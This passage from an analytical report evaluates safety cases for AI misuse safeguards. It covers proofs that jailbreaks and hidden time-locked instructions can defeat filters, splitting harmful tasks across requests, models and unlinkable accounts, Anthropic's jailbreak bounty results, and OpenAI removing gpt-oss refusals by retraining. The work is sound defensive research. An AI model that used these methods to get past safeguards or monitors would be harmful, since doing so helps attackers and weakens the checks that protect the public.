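Here β measures how strongly a typical sentence from the badly behaved component distinguishes that component from the other. Behaviour is scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and ε is the allowed gap between the model's average behaviour and the bad behaviour.

The proof treats each sentence of the prompt as evidence about which component the text comes from. Each sentence typical of the badly behaved component multiplies the odds that the text comes from that component by about e^β. These odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so a fairly short prompt can cancel out a very large reduction in α.

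For example, let β be 5 and ε be 0.1. If training has reduced α to one in a million, a prompt of four sentences is enough. If training has made the behaviour a thousand times rarer still, with α at one in a billion, five sentences are enough.

Some additional safeguards also only slightly increase the amount of text an attacker needs. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and always shows the user the best-behaved one, the formula adds ln(1,000)/β, or about 1.4 sentences, to the attacker's prompt. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker needs more text in total than with a single prompt. This is consistent with Cisco's finding that most models were more vulnerable in conversation, because the theorem concerns how much text is sufficient, not how often real attackers find it.

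Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B Chat, a downloadable model from Meta. They could not isolate its badly behaved component, so they trained a copy of the model to behave badly as a substitute. Prompts a few sentences long were enough to change the original model's behaviour. However, the experiments measured traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, so they provide little direct evidence about requests for dangerous instructions.

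The theorem does not undermine the inability argument, because no prompt can bring out knowledge that the model lacks. The theorem also would not apply if a developer removed the behaviour completely, so that α is zero, but testing could not show that the removal was complete.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter usually has to use less computing power than the model, or it would add too much to the cost of every answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make harmful prompts undetectable to the filter.

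The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic tools that lock a message quickly but require anyone else to spend a set amount of computing time opening it. The theorem also requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that blocks everything. Under these conditions, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful answers, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

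To prove this, Ball and colleagues designed a model that finds a locked instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt, takes the time needed to unlock it, and follows it. The filter doesn't have enough time to unlock the instruction, and until it is unlocked, the prompt looks exactly like an innocent one. A filter that accepts nearly all innocent prompts will therefore accept nearly all of these too.

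The conclusion is that no method of filtering prompts works for every possible model. A filter might still work for the model a developer wants to release, which nobody designed to open locked instructions. Ball and colleagues concede that their model behaves in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked contrived have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum users in 2016.

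The main theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but two further theorems do. They cover any filter that cannot break modern encryption, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker using a cryptographic key. This might happen if somebody had tampered with the model's training, but Clymer and colleagues' safety case assumes that nobody has.

Ball and colleagues also proved that a filter on answers can fail even with more computing time than the model. In that theorem, harm depends on a standard that neither the filter nor the model can access. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about whether a filter would detect plain instructions for making a known weapon.

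All these theorems concern filters that cannot inspect the model's internal workings. They do not cover the model's own refusals or monitors that read its internal signals.

The table compares the main results with the conditions a developer is likely to face.

| Result | Does it cover a filter that may block harmless requests? | Does it cover a filter as capable as the model? | Does it cover an attacker with limited time? | Does it cover account bans? |
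|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, on programs | No, since the filter can block whatever it cannot verify | Yes | No | No |
| Glukhov and colleagues, on answers | Yes, unless it blocks everything | Yes, if it sees only the answer | No, since the attack may take thousands of requests | No |
| Wolf and colleagues | No, it concerns the model alone | No, it concerns the model alone | Partly, since the prompt is short but may be hard to find | No |
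| Ball and colleagues, main theorem | Only if it still accepts most innocent prompts | No | Yes, since the harmful prompts are quick to produce | No |

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. These measures can work where a filter on single requests cannot, but attackers can make them harder to apply.

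### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

An attacker can divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless, request each part separately and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that no filter on individual requests can prevent this without also refusing people who want the same parts for ordinary purposes. They added that the attack isn't always practical, because the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A novice may not know this.

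An attacker can also send the parts to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refused malicious requests with a weaker one that usually complied but often lacked the skill. They gave the difficult but harmless part of each task to the capable model and the easy but malicious part to the weaker one.

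One of their experiments had 300 tasks, each to write a working program that contained a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time, although Claude 3 Opus never received a malicious request. This was the largest gain in the experiment. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded 25 per cent of the time alone and only 31 per cent with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged success instead of security experts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

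These models are now old, but the result exposes a gap in the always-refuses claim. A model could refuse every harmful request and still increase what attackers can do, so better refusal training would not close the gap. In Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, a request takes no extra time to get past the safeguards if there is no reason to block it, so safeguards would not slow down an attacker who could divide the whole project into such requests. To measure how much a model helps such an attacker, a developer would have to let its red team divide tasks and use other companies' models.

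Real attackers have also divided up tasks. Linder and colleagues discuss GTG-1002, a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which individual requests could look minor while together supplying decisive parts of an attack. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* cites the campaign to argue that safeguards on individual requests are necessary but not sufficient. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who obtained remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as ordinary job seekers do. The developer could detect the scheme only by comparing many users' activity.

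Researchers have since built larger tests of this kind for AI agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divides 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts each. It runs each part through three safety classifiers, without the rest of the task, to check that the part looks harmless.

### Whether account bans can stop divided tasks

A monitor that can link an attacker's requests can track the combined answers and block the last part the attacker needs. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the attacker spreads the parts over accounts that the developer cannot connect.

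They proved a limit for an ideal monitor that remembers every request and knows exactly what each answer contributes. It assumes that the attacker tries each part once and that nothing about the accounts distinguishes the attack from ordinary use. The lowest success rate the monitor can guarantee across all the tasks is then

1 − B/D

Among harmless requests for the same parts, B is the average number the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The main set of 91 cyber tasks had 11,393 such requests and D was 1,998, so stopping every task would mean blocking 17.5 per cent of them. If the developer were willing to block only 1 per cent, the attacker would still succeed about 94 per cent of the time on the least protected task.

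The monitor works better when ordinary users return with recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones, because it can treat new accounts as more suspicious. But this advantage disappears when the attacker can retry. In one experiment, an attacking program whose only feedback was which requests got through succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for one with a fixed approach. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies, and none stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1 per cent of the harmless requests for the same parts or more than 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones.

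These success rates do not measure how many harmful projects an attacker could divide in this way. All the tasks were artificial programming exercises, and of the 491 they screened, the researchers kept only the 262 that their attacker could complete from separate parts. They then narrowed these to the 91 for which they had enough harmless requests for a fair comparison.

For a safety case, the most useful conclusion is that bans depend on whether the developer can link accounts. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. A developer that relies on bans would need evidence that at least one of these works against the attackers it has in mind. If replacement accounts are as cheap as FAR.AI's Adam Gleave believes, an ordinary sign-up process would not be enough.

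### What a certified defence guarantees

Some defences are proven to work against every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents such a defence against attackers who add text to a harmful prompt so that a filter no longer recognises it.

Their method, called erase-and-check, removes tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) from the prompt, up to a set number, and runs an ordinary safety filter on the original and each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. The proof is that if an attacker has added no more than the set number of tokens, one of the versions checked is the harmful prompt without the additions. If the filter flags that prompt by itself, the system will also block it with any such additions.

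With Llama 2 as the filter, the method provably detected 92 per cent of the harmful prompts in a standard test set, whatever 20 tokens an attacker added at the end. It also correctly accepted 97 per cent of harmless prompts. No red team could establish the 92 per cent figure by testing every ending, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁹⁰ 20-token endings. The guarantee does not cover the other 8 per cent of harmful prompts, which the filter missed even with nothing added.

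The computation required rises steeply as the attacker gets more freedom. The table shows this for a 100-token prompt, using the growth rates that Kumar and colleagues derive.

| What the attacker may add | Approximate number of versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 20 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 2,000 |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | 4 million |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

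Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants that check only some of the versions, but these lack the guarantee. One caught more than 90 per cent of the prompts from a known attack method while checking 30 per cent of the versions.

In a safety case, a certificate of this kind could support a rate claim about a named set of requests and a precisely defined class of changes. That class includes only additions to a prompt that the filter already recognises as harmful, not rewording, translation or splitting a task into parts. The certificate would not have helped with Irregular's pair of requests either, because the attacker only had to leave something out.

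## Claude Opus 4: a release that depended on its safeguards

Without a proof that covers every harmful request, a developer with a potentially dangerous model has to use test results to argue that its safeguards are hard enough to defeat. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help with biological weapons.

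### Why Anthropic could not argue inability

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and commits the company to stronger protections for any model that reaches one, or that it cannot show to be far enough below it. The threshold at issue for Claude Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections for such a model, called AI Safety Level 3, guard against misuse by users and theft of the model's *weights*, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy.

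Anthropic had judged its earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be safely below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests that stand in for work on such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not concluded that the model was over the threshold, but it applied the protections as a precaution and said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

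The developer bears the burden of proof in an inability argument, so this one failed because the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic still relied on inability for greater dangers when it determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection. It also did not require its security standard to protect against the most capable state-sponsored hackers, because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them do harm.

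### The argument for release

The fullest public version of the argument is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), from which the company removed sensitive details. Set out as a safety case, it has five steps:

1. The safeguards must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interprets this as a duty to identify the likeliest routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way.
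2. On the likeliest route, a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting them takes a "highly effective" universal jailbreak, one that brings out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in the domain.
3. Such a jailbreak will rarely be public, because it is hard to find and Anthropic will notice and fix it quickly.
4. Six other routes are unlikely, including a privately held jailbreak, misuse of a trusted customer's access and theft of the weights.
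5. Anthropic will review the argument at least once a year and act within 30 days if it learns of a change that could materially weaken it.

This argument combines a claim about how hard the safeguards make misuse with a claim about response time. Anthropic does not claim that the safeguards always work, and it sets no numerical limit on risk because it has no solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted attacks of this kind. The argument has no equivalent of the threshold T in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, so its conclusion depends on what counts as a "significant" obstacle. The standard is strict in one respect, because Anthropic compares the harm with what attackers could have done with 2023 tools and so cannot discount harm because a competitor's assistant would have given the same help.

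The table lists the layers of defence and the evidence that Anthropic published for each at the time.

| Layer | What it does | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests. | Anthropic accepts that widely known universal jailbreaks defeat it on most models. |
| Real-time classifiers | They block requests and answers related to biological weapons. | Red teaming of earlier versions and automated tests of the release version |
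| Offline monitoring | Slower and more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards. | No figures |
| Bug bounty | Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. | A "small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks |
| Threat intelligence | Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. | No figures |
| Rapid response | Anthropic retrains the classifiers on newly discovered attacks. | An experiment on past attacks |
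| Vetting | Staff check customers who need access without the classifiers. | A description of the process |

The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's classifiers at first covered only biological ones. They were not meant to stop people obtaining single, commonly available facts. Anthropic also left two groups out of the scope of its security measures: state-sponsored attackers who target the company specifically, and employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

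Anthropic answers each of the six less likely routes only briefly. The least convincing answer is about an attacker who asks only about seemingly harmless topics. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it designed the classifiers to block attempts to get harmful help through benign questions. But if legitimate users send the same questions, a classifier can't reliably block the attacker without blocking them too.

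### How written rules become classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind the real-time layer. The method starts with a *constitution*, a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and buying restricted chemicals is prohibited.

A model without safety training generates requests and answers for every category. Software then produces variations on them, including translations, paraphrases and imitations of known jailbreaks, and another model generates further attacks. The researchers add harmless material so that the classifiers learn which material to allow. When the threat changes, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new training data instead of collecting examples by hand.

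An input classifier and an output classifier are trained on this data. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set level. A user may therefore see the beginning of a blocked answer.

For the first large test, Anthropic asked people to get answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate by the researchers of 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports showed a universal jailbreak, though nine succeeded on more than six questions.

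However, this prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be released. The researchers then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. The two comparisons below use different prompts, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without classifiers | Attacks that succeeded with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
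| Sample of prompts from the red teaming (prototype) | 14% | 0.5% |
| Machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons (practical version) | 86% | 4.4% |

The practical version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and required 23.7 per cent more computation to produce answers. At this point, the system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack was a different one, which was impractical to run.

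Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the focus on a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer that a complex weapons project has many steps. Their best red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting the answer needed at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6 per cent. For a project with two steps, it is 36 per cent. Willison's objection is therefore much stronger for short projects, and it is also stronger if one success makes the next more likely.

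### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a Claude model guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over seven days trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

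After some deliberation, Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be universal and a second to be borderline. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic had said that somebody had passed every level but that no universal jailbreak had yet appeared (The Decoder, 2025).

The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. This does not contradict the earlier test, which used different classifiers and questions, but it shows how little that test's 3,000 hours without a success had established. By the rule of three, the earlier result is compatible with a true rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

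The second result is more useful for a safety case because it includes a measure of effort. According to Anthropic, each of the four participants needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, none of them got the last one in less than three more hours. Such a method meets Anthropic's definition of universal but not the stricter one used by Clymer and colleagues.

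The participants had some advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was good enough, while a novice would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real deployment it could have repaired them.

Fifty hours is still a modest obstacle. In the invented example with 75-day attempts, a 50-hour search for a jailbreak would leave about 90 per cent of the uplift. The argument for release therefore depends on novices being much slower than these participants, and on Anthropic fixing jailbreaks before novices can use them.

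### Tests of the version that Anthropic released

Anthropic could not apply these hours directly to Claude Opus 4. It acknowledged that the classifiers it planned to release were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to produce fewer false positives, and both differences could make them easier to defeat.

It compared the two using automated tests. The system that had withstood the first red-teaming test blocked 93.1 per cent of attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty programme, and the release version blocked 98.3 per cent. The release version also blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions. These results are encouraging, but nobody had adapted the attacks to the new classifiers.

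Human testers attacked the release version through the bounty programme and other red teaming. They found several jailbreaks, most of which gave badly degraded answers, and Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all of them. It did not publish how long the testers took to find them.

One experiment tested whether a jailbreak would help a novice. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training, but none in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unrestricted model, and a third had a safeguarded model with an expert's jailbreak built into a tool. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, and the group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both.

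The trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The gap between the jailbroken model and the unrestricted one is better evidence because it was large enough to detect even with so few people. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much. The unrestricted group's success also supports Anthropic's decision not to rely on a claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

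### How quickly Anthropic expected to repair a jailbreak

To test its rapid response, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date. It generated variations on the attacks in the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent, but false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, though deployment could take days.

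Splitting by date was sensible, because a real repair also has to work on attacks that come later. But both halves came from the same programme, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic expects a fundamentally new kind of attack to take weeks or months to deal with.

Anthropic concludes from this and the other evidence that a highly effective universal jailbreak will generally be public on no more than one day in every five to ten, but it does not show how it arrived at these numbers. To see how much depends on them, suppose that the attacker in the invented example can use the assistant only on days when a jailbreak is public, and asks five questions on each of those days.

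| Share of days with a public jailbreak | Answers in 75 days | Uplift (successes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 37.5 | 0 |
| One in five | 75 | 0.025 |
| One in two | 187.5 | 0.1 |
| Every day | 375 | 0.225 |

At either end of Anthropic's range, the safeguards remove most or all of the uplift. But the calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't save up questions and ask them all on the first day the jailbreak works. Someone who could do that would need it to work only once. Anthropic admits that a novice might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without further help. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis because it thinks people with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice.

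### The successor classifiers of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers had found two kinds of attack on the previous design. Both worked because one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about filters on answers rests on the same limitation. The attacks also reduced the model's capability by very different amounts. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another.

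The researchers replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which assesses the answer together with the request. They then split the process into two stages to reduce computation. In the final version, a probe monitors the model's internal signals during every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier. The two scores are then combined, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. On red-teamers' attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which is some evidence that the two layers make different mistakes.

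Red-teamers attacked each design with eight questions. In the table, an attack counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
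| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and the refusal rates are low, but the evidence that the final version is also the hardest to defeat is much weaker because the counts are so small. If this version were no harder to defeat than the previous design and attempts were independent, red-teamers would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one high-risk attack, and about a 32 per cent chance of finding no attack that answered all eight questions.

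The zero in the last row also depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a method that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain, but their test required success on all eight. By their definition, the one high-risk attack on the final version was a universal jailbreak, and a red-teamer found it in 30 hours. The whole programme took an estimated 1,736 hours.

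The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, but experts outside the programme have since found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The AI Security Institute's automated technique of February 2026 also suggests that a bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that specialists with software would find. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on later Claude models, but its attacks could not adapt to the models' responses.

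### AI Lab Watch's comparison of four developers

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 post on his blog AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) noted that four developers had stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological capabilities and now said that safeguards kept those models safe. He judged that Anthropic, and to a lesser degree OpenAI, had published decent evidence for robust safeguards, "but not a full valid safety case".

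| Developer and first models concerned | Stein-Perlman on safeguards against misuse | Stein-Perlman on security against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 and 4.1) | Reasonable plan and decent evidence, the best of the four | Adequate if true, but with a dubious exception for insiders |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5) | Reasonable plan and decent evidence | Nothing substantive published |
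| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | Almost no information | A credible claim to a level too low for the risk |
| xAI (Grok 4) | Unspecified "filters" and dubious claims | A very implausible claim, without justification |

xAI's claims show why a refusal rate needs support. The company reported that Grok 4, even without filters, answered no harmful requests by default and 1 per cent with a jailbreak. Yet Stein-Perlman found that the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. He allows that xAI may have intended this and that its safeguards may be narrow but effective. Without a definition of the requests it tested, nobody outside the company could tell.

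Stein-Perlman considers model theft a bigger problem than misuse through a developer's own service. He notes that Anthropic added the exception for insiders shortly before it had to meet the standard, and he presumes that it could not meet the old one. He argues that many outsiders could exploit this exception by hacking an employee. He also writes that companies avoid discussing the possibility that a sophisticated thief steals a model and the copy later spreads to others. Anthropic lists a widely shared stolen copy among its threats, but addresses it in a few lines, mostly by citing its own security.

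Few developers were writing full safety cases at the time. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes some developers as only beginning to explore documentation inspired by safety cases.

### The missing links

Stein-Perlman doubts whether developers keep their safeguards running all the time, but does not say what else a full safety case would have added. Anthropic's argument has several gaps compared with Clymer and colleagues' claim tree.

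Anthropic kept its detailed threat models internal to avoid encouraging misuse, so outsiders could not check whether the chosen routes were the most likely ones or whether the test questions represented those routes. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the threats and had outsiders test the classifiers, but it named nobody outside the company who had reviewed the whole argument.

Anthropic also published no evidence of how soon it would notice a jailbreak that the people using it kept secret. Without such evidence, a repair time of a few days does not establish a limit on how long a secret jailbreak stays useful. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would find or buy a jailbreak long before bounty hunters found it, but offers no data on how often this happens.

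Two other gaps were how many hours it took to defeat the released classifiers and how often they blocked harmless requests. Users could notice the mistaken blocks. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post reported that Claude had stopped mid-sentence while discussing how a fictional galactic empire might control its planets. He suspected that a mention of genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter.

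Cunningham and colleagues' paper partly filled both gaps eight months after the release. Their "previous design" guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model that the release classifiers had guarded in the bounty programme before launch. It covered more kinds of weapon than those classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues do not say that it was the same system. The design refused about one in 1,400 ordinary requests. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the red-teamers reported that these took 27 hours to find on average, little more than half the 50 hours that Anthropic had reported from the public challenge when it made the case for release.

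## gpt-oss: refusals that users can remove

Anthropic could block answers, ban accounts and repair its classifiers after release because it kept the weights of Claude Opus 4 private. In August 2025 OpenAI released two *open-weight* models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run, so it had to justify the release without those measures.

### Why refusal stops counting

The downloaded model includes its refusal training. But when people run it on their own computers, the developer's classifiers and account checks don't apply, and the developer can't see what they ask.

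Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the published version of gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers to between 97.9 and 99.3 per cent of known jailbreak prompts, depending on the topic. A claim about refusal rates based on those figures would no longer be true once someone had retrained the model to stop refusing. A claim about how difficult it is to get unsafe answers would be no stronger, because one skilled person can do the retraining and share the result. People had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models.

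The developer also can't undo the release. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that can restrict access to its model if the risk rises too far. Nobody can do this for copies on other people's computers, so those copies would still be in use even if a later safety case concluded that an open-weight model was no longer safe.

Refusal training still helps companies that build products on gpt-oss and want it to decline their customers' harmful requests. But it does little to stop a determined attacker, so it provides no evidence about what such an attacker could do.

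### Testing the most dangerous version

Wallace and colleagues criticise developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating possible harm from how often the released model refused. OpenAI instead retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

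OpenAI then compared the results with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. The table shows how the retrained model did on four biology tests.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
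| Practical laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below that expert |

The published version scored about zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer. A developer that tested only this version would have learned nothing about how well the model could answer them without refusals.

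OpenAI also compared the retrained gpt-oss-120b with its closed model o3, because it had already judged o3 to be below High. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The two models scored about the same on average on four further tests, which were run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

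In cybersecurity, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools. Removing refusals made no difference here, because gpt-oss-120b had not refused any of the cybersecurity tests.

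OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field.

### The argument for release

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss-120b did before retraining. The retrained version was generally the most capable of the group. But OpenAI had not retrained the other models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could get from those models.

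Set out as a safety case, the argument has four steps:

1. Attackers can remove the refusals, so the argument gives them no weight.
2. Even after extensive retraining, the model does not have High capability in biology or cybersecurity.
3. In biology, other open models already offer nearly as much.
4. The release therefore adds little risk.

This combines an inability argument with a comparison to similar models, and each partly compensates for a mistake in the other. If gpt-oss is somewhat more dangerous than the tests suggested, the similar models already available limit how much harm it adds. If it is more capable than those models, it may still be unable to give dangerous help. The conclusion is a claim about risk, but OpenAI did not quantify that risk.

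### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. In a later account of its external testing, OpenAI said it had not asked outsiders to repeat the work because the retraining took so many resources.

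METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of these, one fewer than OpenAI claimed. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The transcripts METR initially saw came from a retrained version of another model, o4-mini.

METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. Before this assessment, o3 had beaten the expert scores on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. So the judgement that o3 was below High, and therefore the comparison between o3 and gpt-oss, may have depended heavily on one skill, finding errors in laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added for gpt-oss, gives that judgement some further support because o3 also scored below the experts on it.

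When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below certain experts, but they can't tell how close it came to High. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft from its discussion of the thresholds. METR said its conclusions did not change.

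### How the inability argument can fail

OpenAI's tests give a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model, but the argument depends on an upper bound that holds for as long as copies exist. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training datasets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Retraining methods will also improve.

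Someone with no malicious intent could also make the model dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assessment did not cover this case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers have to consider the whole range of versions other people might make. It treats worst-case tests like OpenAI's as a necessary step before an open release.

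In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released with open weights in June. Z.ai attributed all of the new model's gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai probably has more expertise than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but its result makes it harder to assume that a model's capabilities will stay close to their level at release.

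### How the comparison can fail

The comparison with available models becomes easier to pass each time somebody releases a better one. Suppose models become dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open model scores 40, and each new release scores three points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the seventh release scores 61 and is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Anthropic's comparison with the tools of 2023 avoids the problem because that baseline stays fixed.

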